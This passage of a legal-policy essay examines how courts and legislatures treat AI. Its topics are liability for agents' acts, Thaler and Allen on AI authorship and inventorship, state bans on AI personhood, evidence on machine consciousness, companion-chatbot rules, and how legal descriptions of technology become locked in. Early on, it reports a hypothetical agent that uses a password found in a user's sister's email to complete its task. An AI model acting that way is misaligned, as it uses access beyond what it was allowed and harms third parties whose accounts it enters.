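The California statute bars a defence but doesn't make anyone liable. Defendants may still offer evidence about causation, other people's fault and whether they could have foreseen the harm. A company whose agent did something strange can't argue in its defence that the AI acted by itself, but it can argue that no careful developer would have expected the behaviour. The two arguments will often rely on the same evidence.

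The first argument for always attributing an agent's acts to people is that a company can pay the victim and change the product, while a program has no money and nothing to lose. If autonomy were an excuse, a business could reduce its liability by replacing its clerks with software and supervising the software less. Attribution also doesn't require anyone to have foreseen each step, since negligence usually requires only that the defendant could have foreseen the general kind of harm. An engineer couldn't have predicted that Ben's agent would find that particular email, but could have predicted that an agent told to get something will use whatever passwords it comes across. The provider could have made the agent ask before using a new password.

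AI agents will still sometimes cause harm that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, and negligence law leaves that loss with the victim. Employers already face a stricter rule, under which they pay for the wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work, even if they hired and supervised them carefully. The main limit, which an English court recognized in *Joel v. Morison* (1834), is that an employer isn't liable for an employee who has gone off on "a frolic of his own". Judges could apply a similar rule to AI agents without treating software as a legal person. Since a program can't be careless, they would ask whether its act would have been wrongful if a person had done it. California's legislators took a similar approach when they wrote of conduct that would be a crime if a human had committed it.

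Such a rule would have to specify who takes the employer's place. When a company puts an agent in front of customers, as Air Canada did with its chatbot, the company is the obvious choice. For Ben's agent, the provider is a better choice than Ben, because it trains the agent, sets its limits and keeps the records, while Ben can only write instructions and turn it off. The Perplexity ruling points towards the user instead. HaystackID cites the technology writer Mike Masnick, who expects platforms to start pursuing the people who send agents to their sites.

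Attribution is much harder to justify for punishment than for compensation, because most serious crimes require intention or knowledge. Wu cites the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who propose holding the people and companies that use AI to objective standards of conduct because the programs have no intentions. Objective standards work for compensation, where a court can order payment for careless behaviour. Ben's sister could get her money back without proving that anyone meant to use her password, but a prosecutor who charged Ben or an engineer with hacking would have to prove that intent.

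## Laws and rulings that deny a model is an author, a person or conscious

The Ninth Circuit held that Perplexity's Assistant could not be the one accessing Amazon, because the anti-hacking statute punishes "whoever" does so and a program is not a "whoever". The judges did not have to ask whether the software had a mind. Courts usually exclude machines this way, by interpreting a statute's words, while legislators sometimes declare a fact, for example that AI systems are not sentient. Evidence about machines could show that such a declaration is wrong, but it could not refute a court's reading of a statute.

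### The Creativity Machine

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, built an AI system called the Creativity Machine, which generated a picture he titled *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. In 2019 he applied to register the copyright, naming the machine as the author and himself as the owner. The US Copyright Office refused because no human had created the picture. A three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, unanimously upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025).

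The Copyright Act doesn't define "author", so Judge Patricia Millett looked to the rest of the statute and concluded that an author must be human. Copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and some of the author's rights pass to a widow, widower or children. An owner transfers a copyright by signing a document, and joint authors must intend to merge their contributions. Wherever the Act mentions machines, it treats them as devices that people own, maintain and repair.

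Millett argued that the provisions make sense together only if authors are human. She did not claim that an author must have all these attributes. A childless novelist is still an author, and married American women in the nineteenth century were authors even where the law barred them from owning property.

One of her reasons is a claim about machines themselves. In discussing the intention that joint authors need, she wrote, "Machines lack minds and do not intend anything." She cited no evidence for this, but the ruling doesn't depend on it, since a machine with a mind would still have no surviving spouse and no legal capacity to own property. She answered Thaler's policy argument by saying that machines do not respond to economic incentives. She accepted that people might one day build machines that do, mentioned the android Data from *Star Trek*, and left such cases to Congress and the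 Copyright Office.

The court also quoted a commission that Congress had set up to study computers and copyright, which in 1978 described a computer as an "inert instrument" that does only what people direct it to do. This describes a language model poorly, since its developers don't choose its sentences. But Millett used the report to show what lawyers understood "author" to mean when Congress passed the Act in 1976, and that doesn't depend on what later computers can do.

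Thaler pointed out that corporations can be authors of work their employees create. Millett answered that the employer is only "considered" the author. This legal fiction transfers rights from the human who did the work, and no human did the work in Thaler's case.

On March 2, 2026, the Supreme Court refused without comment to hear Thaler's appeal (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*), as the Solicitor General had advised (IPWatchdog, 2026, *Supreme Court Denies Thaler's Latest Attempt to Register Copyright to AI-Generated Image*). Such a refusal doesn't endorse the lower court's ruling. That ruling is also narrower than it may sound, because Thaler had insisted that no human contributed to the picture. He argued too late that he was the author because he had built and used the machine, so the judges never considered the claim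 that most users of AI would want to make.

### 624 prompts

Jason Allen did make that claim in time. In 2022 he made a picture with Midjourney, an AI image generator, and it won a state art competition. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), Allen entered prompts at least 624 times, and each time Midjourney returned four images. He chose one, asked for variations, chose again, and then retouched the result in Photoshop and enlarged it. The Office offered to register his own changes if he disclaimed the generated image. He refused and sued.

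The argument against him has four steps:

1. Copyright protects the way an author expresses an idea, not the idea.
2. A prompt conveys ideas, and the author is whoever decides how to express them.
3. For any given prompt, the system determines most of what appears in the image.
4. So the person who wrote the prompt is not the author of the image.

The conclusion depends on the third step, which is a technical premise. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) limits the conclusion to "current generally available technology". Its example is a prompt for a cat wearing glasses and a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper. The Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2* describes how the resulting picture included a breed, a pose and a facial expression that the prompt had not specified, along with a stray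 human hand.

The Office compares repeated prompting to rolling dice again. Image generators like Midjourney do start from random noise, but the main problem is that Allen didn't decide what most of the image looked like. That would still be true if he had fixed the noise so that the same prompt produced the same image every time. A tester could measure his control by running one prompt a hundred times with different noise each time. Details that change between runs don't come from the prompt, while details that recur might come from the prompt or from the model's general tendencies. The tester could find out which by deleting the relevant words and running the prompt again.

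Allen objects that photographers get copyright even when chance shapes the picture, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Copyrighting AI and Art*. This is a good reply to anyone who demands complete control, since a street photographer doesn't choose the passers-by. But she does choose the angle, framing and moment, and Allen would have to identify similar choices in the generated image. He made this harder by refusing to show the Copyright Office his prompts. Both sides cite *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony* (1884), in which the Supreme Court protected a portrait because the photographer had posed the sitter and arranged the costume and light.

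Sookman (2025), in *Understanding the Copyrightability of AI*, objects that a detailed prompt can contain protected expression, because copyright in a novel covers its plot as well as its wording. If a user gives a chatbot a plot worked out scene by scene, the resulting story contains the user's plot even though software wrote every sentence. The Copyright Office already accepts that a drawing uploaded by a user stays protected when it remains visible in the generated image. A detailed plot should probably be treated the same way, though the protection would cover only what the user supplied.

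The government's lawyers conceded in a footnote that models released since early 2025 can edit an image in response to plain English. Nothing in the record suggested that Allen's first 623 prompts had any effect on how Midjourney handled the 624th. With an editing model, by contrast, a user can turn the cat's robe blue or remove the extra hand while keeping everything else, so each instruction builds on the last. The Office's conclusion about prompts could therefore become outdated without any change in the law. Allen's case was still pending on May 28, 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office’s Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026).

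### Inventors

Thaler lost a similar case over patents, *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), in which another federal appeals court held that an inventor must be a human being because the Patent Act calls inventors "individuals". The court did not decide how much a person must contribute when AI helps with an invention. In February 2024 the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) addressed this by applying the *Pannu* factors, a test of whether each of several people contributed enough to count as a joint inventor.

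The USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) withdrew the office's earlier guidance. Examiners now apply the *Pannu* factors only to joint inventorship among humans, and they use the same inventorship standard whether or not AI was involved, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Patent and Trademark Office released Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions*. The guidance treats AI only as a tool that assists inventors, according to IPWatchdog's *USPTO Issues New AI Inventorship Guidance, Snubs Vidal’s Approach* (2025).

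The word "individual" excludes machines as inventors, whether or not AI is described as a tool. That description also doesn't settle the harder cases. An inventor has to conceive the invention, which means forming a definite idea of the complete, working thing. Suppose a chemist asks a model for a molecule that blocks an enzyme, and it proposes one she would never have thought of. Calling the model a tool doesn't show that she conceived the molecule. If the ordinary test is applied strictly, the molecule might have no inventor, and so no valid patent.

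### Consciousness, moral status and personhood

People who argue about whether AI is a person often confuse three ideas. Something is conscious if it has experiences, such as pain or the sight of red. It has moral status if its interests matter for its own sake. It is a legal person if the law gives it rights and duties, so that it can, for example, own property and be sued.

| | Conscious | Moral status | Legal person |
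|---|---|---|---|
| Business corporation | No | No, on most views | Yes |
| Dog | Almost certainly | Yes, on most views | No |
| Snohomish River, Washington | No | Disputed | Has some legal rights, by a 2024 local vote |
| Language model | Disputed | Disputed | No |

Legislators and courts can deny legal personhood without taking a view on consciousness or moral status. Dogs, for example, are not legal persons, but animal cruelty laws protect them. Ehrett (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, recounts suits that the Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal welfare group, brought in New York for two captive chimpanzees, Kiko and Tommy. The project presented evidence that chimpanzees recognize themselves in mirrors and punish those who break their group's norms. An appeals court rejected the claim because chimpanzees cannot bear legal duties, and did not base its decision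 on whether they have inner lives.

By that test, software might one day have a better claim to legal personhood than a chimpanzee. An AI agent can follow the terms of a contract, and it could pay damages if the law let it own money.

### What the states have done

Legislators in 12 American states have introduced bills against AI personhood since 2022, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026). Idaho's came first, before the release of ChatGPT, and most of the public debate over it concerned animals and the environment. Bills in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri copy Utah's definitions and share a list of 11 categories excluded from personhood. Washington's bill lists AI alongside weather and astronomical objects, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*.

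| State | What the text does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, HB 720 | Denies legal personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and environmental entities | Law since 2022 |
| North Dakota | Denies AI legal personhood | Law since 2023 |
| Utah | Bars government bodies from recognizing AI as a legal person | Law since 2024; the Nonhuman Rights Project has challenged it in court |
| Tennessee, SB 837 | Removes AI and "any type of machine" from the definition of "person" | Law since April 2026 |
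| Ohio, HB 469 | Declares AI systems "nonsentient" and denies them personhood | Bill |
| Missouri | Declares AI systems "non-sentient entities" | Bill |
| Oklahoma | Denies AI legal personhood | Passed the House 94 to 2 in March 2026 |

None of the three bills had become law by September 1, 2026, when AI Frontiers counted four enacted bans.

Tennessee's legislators considered a declaration of fact but dropped it. The original bill also defined "life" as a condition that includes "the capacity for growth, reproduction, functional activity", according to LegiList's *SB 837*. Its Senate sponsor, Mark Pody, wanted a line between machines and "God-created life", in the words of the Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026). In April the Senate replaced the text with one sentence excluding AI, algorithms, software, hardware and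 "any type of machine" from the meaning of "person". The House agreed, 93 to 2. Governor Bill Lee signed the bill, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026), and the legislative tracker FastDemocracy lists it as Public Chapter 781. Some trackers, including the law firm Orrick's, still summarize the earlier version.

The enacted Tennessee sentence makes no claim about how software works or what it feels. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* goes much further. It declares AI systems "nonsentient entities for all purposes under the laws of this state" and says nobody may consider them to possess "consciousness, self-awareness, or similar traits of living beings". The bill doesn't define "sentient". It defines "emergent properties" as behavior that a system's creators did not program or expect, but never uses the term again.

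The other sections of Ohio's bill deal with practical matters, and a judge could apply all of them without the declaration that AI is nonsentient. They would bar an AI system from marrying, owning property or serving as a company director. The owner or user who "directed or employed" the system would be responsible for harm, and developers would be liable for defects. A company could not escape liability by labelling its system "aligned" or "ethically trained".

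### Companies that blame their software

Sponsors most often argue that companies must not be able to blame their software. SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* quotes Cody Maynard, who introduced the Oklahoma bill, as wanting to ensure that "companies can't shift off any accidents onto the AI". The law professor Sital Kalantry gave SAN the example of a self-driving car. If the car were a legal person, someone it injured might not be able to hold its manufacturer liable. Ehrett lists this protection for AI companies first among the likely effects of AI personhood.

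If a state made a car's program a legal person and gave it no money, a victim could sue the car and win but collect nothing. Businesses already try to avoid liability in a similar way, through subsidiaries that own almost nothing. Ohio's bill would let victims pursue the parent company when a business sets up an AI subsidiary for that purpose.

But companies have argued that an AI is responsible for its own actions even where no law makes it a person, and courts have rejected the argument without relying on a ban on AI personhood. Air Canada lost its case without any such statute, and California's AB 316, which does not mention personhood, bars the defence that an AI acted autonomously. A ban also does not by itself make anyone liable.

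AI Frontiers argues that personhood could sometimes make it easier to hold someone accountable. It cites the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, who think advanced AI systems might need to own property and make contracts so that courts can penalize them. An agent that pursues goals needs money and computing power, and a judge could take these away. Courts could do this even if the agent were not conscious, just as they fine corporations.

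The comparison with corporations is weak on deterrence, as AI Frontiers partly concedes. Fines work on a corporation because its managers and shareholders dislike losing money. A program's operator can copy it and start again with a new account, so a penalty on one copy might deter neither the operator nor the other copies. Copying would make political rights even riskier, since one company could create millions of voters. AI Frontiers therefore argues that today's language models probably should not be legal persons, and proposes narrow bans on things like AI voting or marriage.

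AI systems have no rights under existing law, so the bans on AI personhood change little for now. According to AI Frontiers, their main effect is to stop judges from recognizing AI personhood later.

Some sponsors have reasons that no evidence could change. Thaddeus Claggett, who introduced the Ohio bill, told reporters that AI systems will "forever and always be non-sentient". He relies on the doctrine of *imago Dei*, that only humans are made in God's image, and added that a donkey able to speak would still not be human. This is a reason to reserve certain rights for humans, whatever machines turn out to be like, but it doesn't show that machines have no feelings, since a donkey can have feelings without being human.

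### The evidence on consciousness

Researchers have three main kinds of evidence on whether a language model is conscious, and none can settle the question. The first is expert opinion. In a survey of 582 AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance that AI systems would have some form of "inner experience" within a decade was at least 25 per cent, according to The Regulatory Review. These researchers know how the systems work, but few study consciousness. They were also forecasting future systems, not assessing existing ones.

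In April 2026 a team at Anthropic reported that one of the company's models contained representations resembling emotions, and that these affected its behavior. Researchers usually establish such an effect by altering a representation and observing whether the output changes, as Lindsey and colleagues did when they replaced a model's representation of Texas with one of California. The finding rules out the claim that emotion words have no connection to anything inside the model, but the team warned that it doesn't show whether a model feels anything. A model trained on human writing would be expected to represent anger whether or not it feels any, because it must predict what an angry person would write next. Anthropic was also studying its own product, although it has called the moral status of its model "deeply uncertain".

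Scientific theories of consciousness offer a more systematic test. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues listed 14 properties that these theories associate with consciousness. Global workspace theory, for example, holds that information becomes conscious when a system with limited capacity broadcasts it to many specialized processes at once. They looked for the properties in several AI systems, including language models. They judged none to be a strong candidate for consciousness, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building a system that had the properties. The Regulatory Review reached the same conclusion about current systems in 2026.

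Butlin and colleagues assumed that performing the right computations is enough for consciousness. Some theories contradict this. Under integrated information theory, for instance, consciousness depends on a machine's physical structure, so a program on an ordinary computer would not be conscious whatever it computed. The theories also conflict with each other about humans, and scientists developed them by studying brains.

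A model's own statements add very little evidence about whether it has feelings. Developers train chatbots on what people have written about their inner lives, and often train them further on how to answer questions about themselves. A chatbot would probably produce fluent descriptions of feelings whether or not it had any, much as Google's chatbot produced a confession it had no way to check.

Ohio's declaration is therefore probably right about the systems on sale today, though nobody has proved it. But the bill defines AI as software or machines that can simulate "humanlike cognitive functions" and expressly includes future superintelligence. No one has evidence about systems that don't exist yet. Tony Rost, who runs an organization called The Harder Problem, accepts in The Regulatory Review that the declaration may turn out to be correct, but he objects that the bills provide no way to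 correct it if it doesn't.

### Companion chatbots

Legislators who regulate companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance, have mostly avoided this problem. A New York law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to tell users at the start of a conversation, and at least every three hours in a long one, that they are not communicating with a human. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires a notice if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human. It also requires a reminder every three hours for minors. Both laws require a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts.

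The statement that a chatbot is not human would remain true even if scientists found one that had feelings. New York's definition refers to systems that "simulate" a human or human-like relationship, which suggests that the legislators thought these systems had no real feelings. But the duties don't depend on that view, because they address harm to the user. A teenager can become dangerously attached to a chatbot whether or not it feels affection.

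Reminders may help a user who is confused about what the chatbot is. They probably help less with attachment, since many people who love a chatbot already know it is software. Researchers could test this by comparing users who see the reminders with users who don't.

Tennessee's SB 1580 bars anyone who develops or deploys an AI system from representing to the public that it is, or can act as, "a qualified mental health professional" (LexBlog, 2026). People can sue under the law, and Orrick lists a penalty of $5,000 per violation. The quoted text bans only the claim, although AI Law Wiki describes the law as a ban on therapy chatbots. The text also doesn't imply that software is bad at therapy, since "qualified" refers to credentials as well as skill. It is less clear whether a company breaks the law if its chatbot, unprompted, tells one user in a private conversation that it is a licensed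 therapist.

As introduced, Tennessee's SB 1493 would have made it a felony to knowingly train AI companions for certain purposes, PPC Land reported in *Tennessee senator introduces bill that could make AI companion training a felony*. The version the governor signed in May 2026 only orders a study of AI, due by January 31, 2027, according to FastDemocracy.

A declaration like Ohio's could have its clearest practical effect on the sale of companion chatbots. If a company advertised that its chatbot truly loved its users, a state lawyer suing for deception would normally have to prove that the chatbot did not love them. Under Ohio's bill, the lawyer could cite the statute instead. But the lawyer could also win without the statute by showing that the company had no evidence for the claim.

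## How a legal description becomes hard to change

Once a statute declares AI nonsentient, as Ohio's bill would, lawyers can cite the declaration in later cases, and nobody has much reason to check whether it is still true. A legal description is locked in when it persists because it is hard to change, whether or not it is still accurate. Descriptions can also last because they are accurate, so long survival alone is weak evidence of lock-in.

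### From one ruling to a settled rule

Lock-in can happen in four steps:

1. A judge or legislator describes a technology in order to settle one dispute.
2. Other judges and drafters copy the description, because quoting is quicker than investigating.
3. Companies write contracts and bring lawsuits that assume it. Legislators may draft exceptions to it, which make sense only if it stays.
4. A trial judge who notices a mistake can no longer correct it. Only a higher court or a legislature can, and the people who have relied on the description will resist.

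Under the doctrine of *stare decisis*, a higher court's rulings bind the courts below it, and courts give weight to their own past decisions. In *Path Dependence in the Law*, Hathaway applies three theories of how past choices constrain later ones. Under the theory of increasing returns, each ruling makes a similar ruling more likely next time. Under the evolutionary theory, the law changes in bursts, and each burst starts from the existing rules. Under the sequencing theory, the order in which people consider options can affect the outcome, so if judges take up competing answers one case at a time, the first case can determine which answer wins.

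A rule is harder to change when more parts of the law rely on it, a property that Bell calls embeddedness in *Path Dependence and Legal Development*. Precedent may also keep judges from noticing that the world has changed because, as *The Path Dependence of the Law* explains, a judge who sees nothing new in a case can cite the old ruling without justifying it again. Rulings about language models are especially prone to this problem, because a chatbot can look the same to a court even when it is built on a far more capable model.

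Legislators copy too. Those in three states copied the definitions in Utah's ban on AI personhood. The Regulatory Review notes that coordinated model bills are standard practice in American lawmaking, but identical wording in four states is evidence of only one drafting decision and doesn't show that each state studied AI for itself.

### Loading a program into memory

MAI made computers, and a rival firm, Peak, repaired them. When Peak's technicians switched on a customer's machine, it loaded MAI's operating system into RAM, the working memory that is erased when the power goes off. MAI's licences did not let outside repairers copy the software. In *MAI v. Peak* (1993), the Ninth Circuit held that loading the program made a copy, so Peak had infringed MAI's copyright.

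Under the US Copyright Act, a copy must be stable enough for people to perceive or reproduce the work "for a period of more than transitory duration". Perzanowski (2010) argues in *Fixing RAM Copies* that the court in *MAI v. Peak* ignored this requirement. The court relied on the fact that technicians could read an error log on the screen. This shows that the program was usable, but not how long it must stay in memory to count as a copy. The judges found "no specific facts (and Peak points to none)" against MAI on this point (Digital Law Online). As in *Getty*, a premise entered the law partly because the losing side had not contested it with evidence.

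Some judges read the ruling narrowly. In 1994 a Virginia judge suggested that a program held in memory for seconds might not be a copy, while one held for minutes would be. Most courts, however, took the ruling to mean that anything loaded into memory is a copy. In 1999 a Nevada judge found that scanning a photograph could infringe even if the image had "only the briefest of existence" in RAM. Other courts extended the rule to web browsing and to software that buys tickets automatically.

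In 1998, Congress further entrenched the courts' rule that temporary copies count as copies by adding exceptions to it instead of changing it. One exception solved Peak's problem by allowing people to load a program to repair a computer. The other protected network operators whose equipment makes temporary copies of passing data. Perzanowski thinks Congress acknowledged the rule without approving it. But both exceptions would be largely pointless if temporary copies did not count as copies, and at least one scholar has cited the repair exception as confirmation of the rule.

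The first major break with *MAI* came fifteen years later, in the Second Circuit's *The Cartoon Network LP, LLLP v. CSC Holdings, Inc* (2008). The case concerned a cable company's remote video recorder, which held each fragment of a programme in a buffer for no more than 1.2 seconds. The court ruled that the buffer held no copies. To avoid an open conflict with *MAI*, it interpreted that decision as holding that loading a program "can result in copying" (quoted in Stanford CIS, 2008). *MAI* is still the law in the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, where the largest American AI developers are based.

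The *MAI* judges were right that loading a program reproduces it in memory. But their legal classification became hard to change, as did the habit of not asking how long the copy lasts. The rule could matter again for language models, because a company that runs a chatbot keeps the model's weights in memory while the service runs, far longer than 1.2 seconds. If the weights contain a copy of a novel, every server that loads them makes another copy, even under the Second Circuit's narrower reading.

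### Websites as land

In the late 1990s, American judges began to treat websites as places that outsiders could enter and owners could close. Lemley (2002) objected in *Place and Cyberspace* that this gets the technology wrong. Someone who "visits" a website sends a request to its server, and the server sends back a page, so only data travels.

Judges applied a doctrine called trespass to chattels, which covers interference with movable belongings and normally requires proof of harm. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), a federal judge in California barred a company from collecting eBay's auction listings with automated requests, holding that the requests were likely to harm eBay's servers. He added in dictum that any unauthorized use of the servers deprived eBay of its property. Lemley found that later courts followed the dictum instead of the holding. In effect, they applied the stricter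 rules for land, under which an owner can exclude people who do no damage.

The description did not last long in California. Intel had sued a former employee, Ken Hamidi, for sending its staff emails criticizing the company, and a state appeals court ruled for Intel in 2001. The California Supreme Court reversed that ruling in 2003 because the emails had not damaged Intel's computers or impaired how they worked. Elsewhere the issue stayed largely open, according to *Cyberproperty in the United States*.

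Spatial language also remains in the anti-hacking statute. In the Perplexity ruling, the Ninth Circuit defined access as entering a computer. But the judges also asked which machine exchanged data with Amazon's servers, the kind of question Lemley wanted courts to ask. He didn't expect courts to give up the metaphor, but he wanted them to take account of where it doesn't fit.

In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), a case about indecent material online, the US Supreme Court compared the internet with broadcasting and found that the reasons for regulating broadcasters, such as scarce frequencies, did not apply. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor added that websites could not yet check who their visitors were, but that the technology was changing. Her caution left room for the Court to uphold age checks in 2025.

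Other scholars doubt that the metaphor ever decided much. For *Reading Too Much Into Nothing*, Hricik searched a legal database for texts that mentioned analogy or metaphor in the same sentence as the internet. He found 26 cases and 700 law review articles, and concluded that judges regularly look past such words. But a judge who takes a metaphor literally doesn't call it a metaphor, so Hricik's search would miss the cases that matter most. Fibbe makes a better objection in *Screen-scraping and Harmful Cybertrespass After Intel*. Judges on both sides of these disputes resisted the metaphors, and their rulings may simply reflect how much commercial harm the owner had suffered.

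### Robots without discretion

In 1950 a Missouri court considered a case in which a girl who could not drive had crashed a Jeep. A boy had asked her to take the wheel of his father's Jeep and was telling her where to turn. The court upheld a verdict in her favor, reasoning that she had controlled the Jeep "the same as if she had been a robot" and that the boy was the real driver.

The law professor Ryan Calo collected such remarks and also studied cases about actual machines. *Robots in American Law* (Calo, 2016) covers half a century of rulings and concludes that judges hold poor and increasingly outdated views of robots. *Robots as Legal Metaphors* (Calo, 2016) describes the usual picture of a robot as a machine that looks like a person but can't depart from its instructions. In 1987, for example, a Maryland court had to decide whether the singing mechanical animals at Chuck E. Cheese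 restaurants gave a "performance", which would have made the food taxable. It held that they did not, because a pre-programmed robot has no skill.

It was fair to describe earlier robots as machines that only follow orders, but Calo objects that judges kept that description after engineers had built systems whose behavior surprised their makers. He imagines a car that experiments with saving energy, starts its own engine in a closed garage to recharge the battery, and kills its owner with carbon monoxide. A judge who relies on that description will look for the person who ordered the car to start its engine, even though no one did.

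The outdated picture of machines as only following orders probably did limited damage. Calo acknowledged in a piece for Stanford CIS that in many of the cases the robot was incidental and the result would have been the same without it. No appeals court had to overrule the picture, because judges often used it only as a figure of speech about people. California's legislators have already dropped it, since AB 316's bar on blaming an autonomous AI would be unnecessary if it were true. But the D.C. Circuit was still quoting the "inert instrument" description of computers in 2025.

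| Description | Was it accurate? | How long it held | What undid or narrowed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loading a program into memory makes a copy | Technically yes, but the legal classification is disputed | Since 1993, and still the law in the Ninth Circuit | Exceptions from Congress in 1998, then a rival appeals court in 2008 |
| A website is land that its owner can close | No | About three years in California trespass law; traces remain in anti-hacking law | The California Supreme Court in 2003 |
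| A robot does only what it is told | Yes for early robots, no for later ones | From 1950 at the latest until at least 2016 | New machines, and statutes that assume AI can act unpredictably |

The longest-lasting of the three legal rules was an appeals court's holding that gave copyright owners a valuable right to enforce. California's land rule rested largely on a trial judge's dictum, and the state's highest court removed it in the first suitable case.

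### Fifty-five analogies for AI

In the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, Matthijs Maas collects 55 analogies for AI and groups them by whether they concern what AI is (a black box, a brain), how it works (an agent, autocomplete), how people relate to it (a tool, an animal), what people use it for (a weapon, a companion) or its side effects (a pollutant). Each analogy points lawmakers towards a different problem. Lawmakers who treat AI as a product, for example, will turn to safety rules that apply when a company sells it, and may overlook risks that arise during development.

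Maas, who does not think there is a correct analogy, worries that once a legislature writes one into a definition, the defined term may stop matching the harm the law was meant to prevent. In the 1990s, US export controls restricted "high-performance computers" above a fixed threshold, although ordinary computers kept getting faster. The Outer Space Treaty banned placing nuclear weapons in orbit, and Soviet engineers then built a system that could send them through space without technically putting them in orbit. Compute thresholds for AI models could become outdated in the same way.

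The survey is good evidence that people describe AI in many ways and that these descriptions favor different policies, but it can't show how often a description changed what lawmakers decided.

### Do metaphors change people's judgments?

In the best-known experiment on how metaphors affect policy preferences, which Calo recounts, Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 people an account of rising crime in an imaginary city. When the text called crime a virus, 56 per cent of the recommendations were for more enforcement and the rest for social reform. When it called crime a wild beast, 74 per cent were for enforcement. The shift is large, but as Maas points out, most recommendations were for enforcement in both cases.

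The average effect of metaphor is much smaller. *The Persuasive Effects of Metaphor*, which pooled earlier experiments, found a correlation of only 0.07 between using a metaphor and changing people's attitudes. If literal wording persuaded 46.5 per cent of readers, an effect of that size would mean that a metaphor persuaded about 53.5 per cent. The correlation rose to 0.42 when a text used a single new metaphor early on and its subject was familiar to the reader. *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (Brugman, Burgers and Vis, 2019) found that metaphorical words shifted political attitudes, and that metaphors framing an issue through a whole concept shifted them more.

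Metaphors work best when they are fresh and describe something familiar, such as crime. These conditions are mostly absent from AI cases, because most judges are unfamiliar with language models and "learning" is no longer a fresh metaphor for what the models do.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested descriptions of AI itself. They rewrote published articles in two versions with the same content. In one version, for example, nobody fully understands how models "think and make the decisions they do", and in the other, nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". Some participants read about language models and others about recommendation systems. Before and after reading seven or eight pages, participants ranked the user, the developer and the AI by responsibility for harms, such as a restaurant chatbot giving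 the wrong opening hours. They also answered questions about losing control of AI and about safety testing.

The analysis covered 815 people in the United States. Verbs that made the software sound human had little or no effect on any of these views. A separate group of 97 read articles warning of catastrophe, and their views did shift, so the test could detect a change.

Hou and colleagues measured the effect of one reading session, and they acknowledge that small effects could build up over years of exposure. Their participants had presumably also seen phrases like "the AI thinks" many times before the study, which would weaken any effect.

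Other experiments show that labels can affect how people judge a product. In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020), participants planned a trip with what they believed was a chatbot but was actually a person. The metaphor used to describe the supposed chatbot changed how they rated it.

Legal responsibility seems less sensitive to such descriptions, since people can call a machine a cause, or even blame it, and still hold its maker responsible. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants judged an AI to be more of a cause than the human involved (73 against 60 on average) but blamed the two about equally (65 against 62). *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, cites earlier work in which people held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by a machine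 and expected developers to pay more.

None of these experiments tested judges, who read arguments from both sides and have to give reasons. Researchers could give judges the same evidence on AI training, but tell half that the model "learned from" the books and half that engineers "adjusted its weights to predict" them. Recruiting judges is possible, since Posner and Saran's comparison of GPT-4o with federal judges drew on an experiment with 31 judges, but 31 would be too few to detect an effect as small as the average one. Without such a test, the claim that the word "learning" decided *Bartz* rests on a reading of one opinion.

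### Are descriptions of language models locked in yet?

Judges are already copying some descriptions from one another. Another Michigan judge repeated Judge Behm's passage on "word guessers" in a ruling without new evidence, and better models soon made the passage obsolete. Four states have banned AI personhood without setting an expiry date or requiring a review of the ban. The EU amended its AI Act in 2026 without changing the definition of an AI system.

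Settlements can also preserve a first description by preventing appeals courts from reviewing it. The parties settled both *Bartz* and *Garcia*, so no higher court reviewed Judge Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren or Judge Conway's partial ruling that Character.AI is a product, and lawyers will go on quoting both.

The evidence against lock-in is stronger for now. The Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction against Perplexity less than five months after a trial judge granted it. Judge Chhabria rejected Alsup's comparison two days after Alsup made it, and limited his own ruling to thirteen authors. Courts in Munich and London reached opposite results on whether models contain copies, and both cases are on appeal. The European Data Protection Board rejected the Hamburg authority's view of personal data within the year, and the US patent office withdrew its guidance on AI-assisted inventions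 after 21 months.

Early disagreement doesn't rule out lock-in later. Courts also disagreed about *MAI* in its first years, before most of them settled on the broad reading. A description would be locked in if a court or agency repeated it after someone had shown it to be false, on the ground that it was too late to change. No ruling on language models has reached that point yet. The state bans are the most likely to become locked in, because repealing them takes a majority of legislators and few voters will ask for that.

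Tony Rost, writing in The Regulatory Review, fears that a law can discourage inquiry without forbidding it. He compares the state bills to Congress's Dickey Amendment of 1996, which barred the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) from using injury-prevention funds to "advocate or promote gun control". The amendment did not ban research on gun violence, but funding for it fell by 96 per cent and stayed low for over two decades.

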